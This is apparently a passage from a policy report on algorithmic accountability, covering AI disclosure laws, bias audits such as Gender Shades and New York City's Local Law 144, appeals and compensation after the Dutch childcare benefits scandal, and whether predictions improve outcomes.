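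In March 2026, the Government Digital Service analysed how well Britain's records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is worth measuring, but trust is a poor test of a disclosure rule, because an accurate record of a bad system should make people trust that system less.

Information has changed decisions in individual cases. In August 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, England used an algorithm to set grades, and it unfairly benefited pupils at private schools, as *Designing transparency for government AI* recounts. Pupils could compare their grade with the one their teachers had predicted. After several days of protest, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' predictions. Pupils checked because the grades were their own. The comparison was easy to understand, many families had the same complaint at once, and the government had another set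 of grades available. People refused a benefit or a job usually have none of these advantages.

Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients also influenced a system, because the city consulted it while the design could still change. However, the council could not make the city end the project.

### Seeing a system and controlling it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object to the assumption that people who can see inside a system can hold its owner to account. Information gives people no power if the organisation can ignore them, and publishing a lot of it can hide the important facts. Asking individuals to protect themselves puts the burden on the wrong people. Even the complete code may not show how a system will behave, because its behaviour also depends on data and people, and changes over time. Ananny and Crawford therefore argue for examining how the people and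 machines work together, not only what happens inside the model.

The British police case supports the first point, because police chiefs already knew their face-recognition software was racially biased when they reversed their correction. Publishing the test results could have added outside pressure, but would not have required them to keep the higher threshold.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that most readers don't need to understand a system, as long as a few investigators can. ProPublica needed access to both defendants' scores and their later records to compare them. Lighthouse Reports found the side effects of Amsterdam's correction because the city released its code and calculated totals for the journalists. New York Focus compared the state's short inventory with contracts and public announcements to find what agencies had left out. The inventory omitted a chatbot used by one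 county's social services department, and a spokesperson said the county would take part in the next round.

Disclosure helps mainly when it gives outsiders material they can test, such as code, data or counts by group, rather than a statement that an agency "uses AI responsibly." Investigators also have to persuade someone with authority to act on what they find, so disclosure is most useful when a regulator, court or buyer can impose consequences.

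### The law in December 2026

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. For these systems it goes well beyond disclosure. Its main duties are:

| Subject | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Developer | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, state what the data are supposed to measure, and look for and reduce likely biases |
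| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Developer | Document the system's design and tests before sale, and keep the file up to date for regulators |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Developer | Tell deployers the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and where appropriate its performance for particular groups |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Developer and deployer | Design the system so that people can overrule or stop it, and assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
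| Notice (Article 26) | Deployer | Tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them |

The data article could address causes of bias or error that a model card does not. A developer who has to write down what a label is supposed to measure may notice that medical costs are not the same as medical need. But the instructions article requires results by group only "where appropriate", so a developer could omit them, and the oversight article cannot guarantee that reviewers will notice mistakes.

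Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help the taxi driver correct the figure for his income, but Article 86 does not entitle him to the error rates for other taxi drivers.

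The duties in the table were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in these areas. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A buyer who wants the information sooner, such as the Barcelona employment agency in *Applied and Filtered*, has to require it in the contract.

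#### Colorado

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive American state law on AI. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that removes this duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

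The new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and requires documentation and notice that a tool is in use. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the tool's role, CFO Dive reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless it is delayed by a challenge from xAI that was pending when the governor signed it. Ordinary laws against discrimination still apply. But the change shifts much of the work of finding bias from the company to the person it turned down, who cannot see anyone else's results.

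#### Predictive tools in American health records

A 2024 rule from the US health department requires companies that sell certified health-record software to describe the predictive tools they supply with it. Since January 2025, the companies have had to let hospital staff look up 31 facts about each tool, including its intended use, its training data, whether it uses race or ethnicity, and how the developer tested its validity and fairness.

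The rule gives hospitals the kind of information they lacked when they adopted Epic's first sepsis model, but it has two large gaps. If nobody has tested a tool on outside data, the developer can mark the results of such tests as unavailable. And if a hospital builds a tool itself or buys it from someone else, the software only has to provide a place to record the facts, and the hospital must find them.

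In December 2025 the department proposed removing these descriptions from its certification requirements, as part of a wider cut in regulation. Without the rule, each hospital would have to negotiate for the same information. A large hospital system might get it by threatening to buy elsewhere, but a small hospital that already keeps all its records in one company's software would have little leverage.

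## Auditing the system

An audit makes someone responsible for checking a system, so the check does not depend on a journalist taking an interest. But finding that a model wrongly flags too many taxi drivers does not fix the model. The finding leads to a repair only if someone has both the power and a reason to make one, which depends largely on choices people make before the audit starts.

### The choices behind an audit

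Suppose the city council wants an audit of the benefit office's model. It has to settle six matters, and each can affect the result.

| Choice | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The company that sells the model | The council or a regulator |
| What the auditor examines | The model's scores | Every step from the claim to the letter and any penalty |
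| What access the auditor gets | A table of totals from the seller | Individual records, the model, its documents and the staff |
| Which measure the auditor uses | Share of each group flagged | False positive and miss rates by group, with labels checked on a random sample |
| Who sees the result | The seller | The public, including the underlying counts |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing | A deadline for repair and a new test |

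Examining the wrong thing can mislead even an honest and competent auditor. The American company pymetrics builds models that score job applicants on how they play short online games. In a study the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid disadvantaging any group. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) instead examined what the company's models recommended for real applicants. In about a tenth of the positions they could test, the model recommended black applicants much less often than the group it recommended most. Both studies can be right, because a constraint that holds on training data may fail on the people who later apply.

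An audit can also cover too little of the process. *Applied and Filtered* argues that a check of hiring totals would have cleared Barcelona's employment agency, despite disparities at individual steps.

### What access adds

An auditor who can only submit cases and see the scores can still test whether changing one detail of a claim changes its score. This test shows how the model reacts to that detail, but not how often it is wrong about real claimants. An auditor with the office's records can count groundless letters in each group, and one with access to the model itself can find out which features drive the scores. The auditor may learn only from the design documents or the staff that the label records a caseworker's suspicion rather than a proven error.

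Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to a model's internal calculations allows stronger tests, and that information about how the model was developed helps auditors decide what to test. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a finding of no problems means much less from someone who could only submit questions. Developers worry that access will expose trade secrets, so the paper proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards.

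Unusually good access to data let Bommasani and colleagues find a pattern that no audit of a single employer could have found. Pymetrics provided records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022 and agreed that it could not edit or veto their research. Because each applicant had a number, the researchers could follow the same person from one employer to another. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, which is more than would be expected if the models judged people independently.

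The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a positive recommendation from at least 52 of them. But to be 99.9% sure of at least one positive recommendation, an applicant would have had to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

Pymetrics gave this access voluntarily, and the access ended in December 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

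### An audit that led to change

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) could guess people's gender from photographs. They needed no special access to the software. They submitted 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries and compared the errors by gender and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

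*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | In the first audit | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

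*Actionable Auditing* reports that all three companies named in 2018 released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, with the largest improvement for darker-skinned women. Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems* reports that Amazon's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

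The audit probably had an effect, because the three named companies updated their software quickly and improved most where the audit had found the worst results. But the comparison does not prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so their software may also have been improving, and the three named companies may already have planned their updates.

The developers were likely to respond to the audit for three reasons. They owned the models and could update them for all their customers at once. Better data could reduce the fault, and *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms* reports that IBM and Microsoft promised to diversify their training data. The audit also produced a simple number that let customers compare competing products by name.

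The second test was a useful check on IBM's own test. IBM had reported a tenfold fall in errors on darker-skinned women, but its error rate on the original portraits only halved. A developer who knows the test can also influence the result, for example by training on similar pictures.

The audit covered only one task, guessing gender from faces, so it gave little assurance about other uses of face analysis, such as matching a suspect to a police photograph. The software that British police used for that purpose still had a large racial gap in 2024. The audit also did not address whether anyone should be guessing strangers' gender this way.

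### New York City's audit law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Employers hire their own auditors, though an auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer.

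The main measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out the share of applicants selected in each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, and then divides:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators use 0.8 as a benchmark, called the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate, but the benchmark is only a rule of thumb, and small samples can easily produce a low ratio. If the tool had selected 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

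When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at the auditing company Holistic AI, argued in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and that group includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women, the ratio of interview rates, which is what matters to applicants, is 0.33.

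The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to repair a tool that does badly. It relies on publicity to pressure employers and to let jobseekers avoid tools they distrust. Employers must tell candidates how to request an alternative, but they need not provide one unless another law requires it.

#### Few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a jobseeker would, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers.

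The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. So two employers can use the same tool, and only one may need an audit. Others may not use such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

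Employers also have a financial reason to stay out of the law's scope. A single continuing violation could cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a low impact ratio could expose an employer to a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them may help explain why 96% of the ratios they found were above 0.8. An employer with a bad result could conclude that the law did not apply and leave the result unpublished.

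The number of companies with published audits stayed low. A public tracker listed 25 in September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

#### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list and employers put the reports in different places. Some employers had posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier results.

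Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that nearly all ratios were higher, because each audit covers many groups. The reports in their sample had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 71% of such reports would contain at least one that low. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

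The audits could also understate the problem, because 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much that could matter. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. The group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

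At the lower limit, all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected every one. At the upper limit, they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. For example, say the tool selected 90 of 200 known applicants, or 45%, and the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.90. With 100 applicants of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anything from 90/300 (30%) to 190/300 (63%), so the ratio could lie between 0.60 and 1.27. (A figure above 1 means that this group was really the most selected.)

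Where audits disclosed how many people were missing, this calculation found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. It assumes that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. Assuming instead that they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants reduced the share to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by also reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which its records should show. If it selected 45 of the 100 in the example, the ratio would have to be between 0.71 (90/255 divided by 50%) and 1.10 (135/245 divided by 50%).

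The law allows auditors to use test data instead of data on real applicants when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores will usually give every group about the same result, whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

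#### Pooled data

The law also lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue's tools. That may be legal, but an applicant to Pfizer learns little about how Pfizer uses the tool, especially since employers can set different thresholds.

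Pooling results across jobs can also hide opposite biases. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of white and 40% of black applicants for one job, and 40% of white and 60% of black applicants for another. If equal numbers of each group apply for each job, the ratio of the lower recommendation rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job but 1 when the jobs are pooled.

In the pymetrics data, the pooled selection rates were 58.3% for white, 56.8% for Hispanic, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for black applicants, so every impact ratio was above 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact on black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from black applicants. If the models had selected black and Asian applicants in these positions at the same rate as the most selected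 group, 11,513 more applications from black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have been recommended.

These figures already correct for testing many positions. They cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race, and only one type of test from one vendor. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not establish whether the models were valid or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Still, the difference between the pooled and separate results is large enough to make pooled audits a poor guide. The example in the city's guidance appears to pool data from all positions and employers.

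### How the city enforced the law

The state comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" in its first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received only two, Hoodline (2026) reports. One reason may be that complaints did not reach the department. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls were misrouted, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told a caller to complain to the employer allegedly breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

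Even a working helpline would miss many violations, because applicants can complain about a missing audit only if they suspect that the employer used a tool and know that the law covers it.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which had experts who could have helped.

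In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than rely mainly on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included sending complaints to the right place, consulting the technology office, and checking that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account includes both what the department agreed to do and what it declined.

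Enforcement became more likely in 2026. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, increased the department's budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also gained a research and analytics division for complex investigations and named algorithmic decision-making as a priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in autumn 2026 Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws. A bill proposed in May would create an office to take online complaints about AI and recommend cases for enforcement.

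These changes fill some of the gaps the comptroller identified, but many of the department's announced initiatives concern prices, fees and subscriptions rather than hiring. Stricter enforcement would increase the number and quality of audits, but it might not change the hiring tools themselves. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

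### From a finding to a repair

An audit's findings have to reach someone who can fix the fault. Most employers in New York rent their tools from vendors, and the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. An employer can lower a threshold, stop using the tool or press the vendor for a better one. But a small employer may have little influence over the vendor, and a large one may see no reason to act if it faces no penalty.

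The finding also has to be detailed enough to guide the repair. An impact ratio of 0.7 could come from a biased label, too few training examples, a badly chosen threshold or a real difference in qualifications. To narrow down the cause, an auditor needs individual records rather than just totals, and even those are not always enough.

Consequences can come from a contract, a court or a regulator. The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements, for instance, set numerical targets for reducing disparities and dates for meeting them. The benefit office's contract with the developer could similarly require the office to stop sending letters based on the model if any group's false positive rate exceeds that of other claimants by more than five percentage points, allowing for the margin of error. The developer would then have to find and correct the cause, and the auditor would test the new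 version on recent claims that the developer has not seen. The contract should also specify who pays for this, because otherwise the office may be tempted to dispute the finding.

Publicity can work without such terms, as it did for Gender Shades, but it depends on customers who care and can go elsewhere, and a benefit claimant, for example, cannot choose another benefit office.

### Do audits displace stronger measures?

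Some critics fear that audits make it easier to avoid stronger rules. A legislature can require an audit without banning any product or setting a standard that a company might fail, and then claim to have dealt with the problem. Companies can use the result as a seal of approval, a practice that researchers call audit washing. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Auditors also depend on companies for work, which may make them reluctant to report a failure.

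Local Law 144 partly supports this objection. It leaves out age and disability, an omission that Gerchick and colleagues attribute partly to industry lobbying, and it gives rejected applicants no right to sue. Because employers choose what it covers, no one can use it to tell whether discrimination in the city has risen or fallen.

Auditors have criticised the law too, but they conclude that it needs better audits. Before it took effect, Holistic AI's researchers objected to its measure for tools that produce scores. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify problems with the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio, in the hope that other places will write better laws. Their audit firm, Eticas.ai, has developed software for complying with the existing law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic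 Systems* (2024), also by auditors who have worked under the law, describes audits that go beyond the legal minimum by examining how the company governs the tool and whether it has assessed the risks, as well as the ratios.

Some of the weaknesses come from the rules rather than from auditing itself. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city didn't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process, and left questions of access and evidence largely to the auditor. Clearer rules could fix that. They could also require separate results for each position and a public archive of audits, and forbid invented data.

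The auditors' reply is convincing about the quality of audits, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody has to act on a bad result, and better measurement wouldn't create that obligation. There is little evidence, however, that audits have displaced anything stronger. The law left existing rules against discrimination in place, and nobody knows what the council would have passed instead. A minimum standard also needs someone to measure whether a system meets it, so excluding audits from the policy would make a stronger law harder to enforce. It would be more useful to demand that legislators put the standard, the auditor's access and the deadline for repair in the same law.

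## Compensating people harmed and deciding whether to stop

Repairing a model helps the people it will score next, but not a man who lost his housing benefit last year because it wrongly flagged him. He needs the office to reverse the decision and correct any fraud record it passed to other agencies. If he fell behind on his rent and lost his home, he also needs compensation. An appeal usually reverses the decision without correcting those records or compensating him.

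### How few people appeal

Good figures on appeals against automated decisions are scarce. The closest substitute is data from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older and disabled Americans. These plans often require approval before treatment, and insurers increasingly use software to process the requests, though people also help decide them.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. There were about 380,000 successful appeals and over 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged.

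The unchallenged denials were probably right more often than the appealed ones, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But if 11% of the unchallenged denials were wrong, those errors would outnumber the successful appeals.

A high success rate on appeal does not prove that the first decision was careless, since a doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. The rate also depends on who checks the insurer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may make insurers look harder at the appeal. Insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals or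 the reasons for reversals, so outsiders can't tell which faults caused the reversals.

One lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that plays a part in decisions about care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm.

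### Using appeals to repair the system

If the office pays the taxi driver and closes his file, the model will flag the next taxi driver for the same reason. To prevent that, the office has to record why each appeal succeeded, correct the label in the training data, and count the successful appeals by cause and by group. It should also search its records for other decisions with the same fault and correct them without waiting for those people to complain.

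Counts of appeals can give a false picture of where mistakes occur if some groups appeal more than others. Suppose the office wrongly penalises 200 people in district A, where 5% of them appeal, and 100 in district B, where 30% do. If every appeal succeeds, the office records 10 mistakes in A and 30 in B, although it made twice as many in A. Retraining on those corrections alone would mostly help B. The office therefore also needs to check a random sample of the penalties that nobody appealed.

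### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a machine-learning model to find incorrect claims for childcare benefit. Amnesty International reports that the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality and adjusted itself over time. An official had to review each flagged claim but got no information about why its score was high. The authority suspended benefits, demanded money back, and falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A disproportionate number of these parents were from ethnic minorities. Some families lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

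The model was only part of the cause. Amnesty International also blames rigid interpretations of the law, harsh debt recovery, and pressure on the authority to prove its efficiency by recovering as much money as possible. Removing nationality from the model might have spread the accusations more evenly, but the families it flagged would still have faced the same demands.

The government paid €30,000 to each family it recognised as falsely accused. A flat payment spares families from having to prove every loss, but someone still has to decide who qualifies. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 parents who were not victims received €30,000 or more, a total of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal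 warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The finance ministry will not ask for the money back.

Parents with larger losses can claim more, but these claims have been processed slowly. A foundation runs one of the two routes for them. In September 2026 it was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). That implies roughly 10,000 remaining claims, which would take until mid-2029 at the September pace. In October the responsible minister said a year's delay would cost about €200 million, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports. The whole operation's budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris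 toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

Money also can't repair everything. The authorities had placed some of the families' children in care, and the government promised to review those cases. In September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review of all the files was not going ahead for the time being. Two months later a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children, as the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) noted in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

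A deployer can speed up any later repair by recording the score, the model version and any resulting penalty for each decision. It can then use these records to find most of the people it harmed, instead of inviting applications and checking which are genuine.

### Michigan's fixed rules

MIDAS, the Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud, applied fixed rules and did not learn from examples. One rule spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the system would calculate that she earned $500 every week, including the weeks when she truthfully reported earning nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake by averaging annual income over fortnights.

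The state needed people's actual weekly earnings, or staff to ask about a discrepancy before calling it fraud. More training data or reweighting could not have helped, because the system was not trained on data.

Michigan used the automated fraud assessments from 2013 to 2015, according to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022). In 2022, seven years after it stopped, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. That is less than $1,000 for each person falsely flagged, though not all of them shared in the settlement and the state had refunded some money separately.

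### Old decisions usually stand

Most organisations that stop using a harmful system do not revisit the decisions it influenced. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that people had campaigned against. Owners had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place. In most cases where a system had been in use, the researchers found no sign that anyone reconsidered its past decisions. For example, employers did not rescreen rejected résumés.

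Compensation was even rarer, and could depend on who had sued. Arkansas had used an algorithm to set disabled people's home-care hours, and severely cut some people's hours. It paid $460,000 to three people who sued, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. By contrast, a settlement in Idaho guaranteed that everyone whose home-care budget an algorithm had cut would keep the original amount. No owner in the study compensated people for psychological harm or other non-material losses.

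### Does a prediction change what happens to anyone?

Before paying for another repair, a deployer should consider whether it needs the predictions at all. They may be too inaccurate for the purpose, or they may be accurate but not change what staff do for people.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools accurate scores estimating each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time, using more than 40 features such as test results, absences and family income. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated these scores for about 215,000 pupils whose later results they knew.

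| Risk label | Graduated on time |
|---|---|
| Low | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate | 83% |
| High | Under 70% |

Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating, the system gave white pupils a score of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have helped white pupils before others who were just as likely to graduate.

To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the threshold for a high-risk label. They estimated that the label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from −2.0 to 11.6. At the threshold between low and moderate risk, they estimated an increase of 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

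The study therefore found no reliable gain, but it does not rule out a large one. It also provides little evidence about pupils far from the thresholds, who may have needed help most. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools that was no more encouraging. It found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or low grades.

One possible explanation is that schools did not know what to do with a warning or lacked the money to act on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe how schools should respond and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Without those records, a better model would have been just as hard to evaluate.

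Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have done as well by targeting schools instead of pupils. Five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts, and within a school, individual features added little to the prediction. Their argument depends on help working equally well for any pupil who is not very likely to graduate. If tutoring works much better for the pupils at greatest risk, individual scores could still be useful. They caution against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

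Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools would be easier to act on. A school with a high dropout rate can hire teachers or counsellors without deciding which of its pupils are likely to fail.

### Better predictions or more places

When a programme can't help everyone, its managers can spend money on finding the right people or on helping more of them. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, developed a way to compare the two. Their measure of success, *V*, is the share of the worst-off people whom the programme reaches:

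*V* = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(*α*), Φ⁻¹(*β*); √*R*²) / *β*

Here *α* is the share of the population the programme has room for, *β* is the share that counts as worst-off, and *R*² is the share of the variation in outcomes the predictions explain. The model assumes outcomes and predictions follow bell curves. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a cut-off on a standard bell curve, and Φ₂ gives the probability that a person falls below both cut-offs.

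A hypothetical town has 1,000 jobseekers, of whom 200 will be out of work the longest. Its employment office has 200 places on a support programme and a model with an *R*² of 0.25.

| | Places | *R*² | Worst-off people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 0.25 | 87 |
| Better predictions | 200 | 0.45 | 109 |
| More places | 400 | 0.25 | 138 |

Choosing at random would reach about 40 of the 200, so the model is already useful. Improving it substantially would reach 22 more people, while doubling the places would reach 51 more, about 2.3 times as many. The office should therefore buy the places unless they cost more than 2.3 times as much as the improvement. If the places cost €400,000 and the better model €100,000, for example, the model is the better purchase.

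Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that, for small changes, extra capacity does at least as much good as an equal increase in *R*² over a wide range of conditions, including when *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of people are in need, and there are no more places than people in need. Better prediction does more good when the model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes. It can also do more good when the model is nearly perfect and the programme has just enough places for everyone in need.

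The researchers then tested the approach on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, where the bell-curve assumptions do not hold. Their model had an *R*² of 0.15, which they describe as typical for this kind of prediction. With places for 10% of jobseekers, the model found 28% of those who would be out of work for over a year, and with places for 25%, it found 56%. Finding three quarters of them would take places for about 40% of jobseekers, although only about 15% were at risk. A much simpler model that fits on a sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse, so an office might save money on software and spend it on caseworkers.

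The calculation leaves out any harm from a wrong flag. That is reasonable for a training course, but not for a fraud investigation, where doubling capacity would mean sending many more groundless letters. The calculation also counts everyone reached, whether or not they are helped, and neither option is worth buying if the course doesn't get anyone a job.

### The case against predicting individuals' futures

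*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then base a decision on the prediction, as when a court detains someone because a model predicts they will reoffend. The paper's list of flaws includes badly chosen labels and the lack of a real chance to contest a decision. It adds that an accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision, and that people change after the developer has collected the data.

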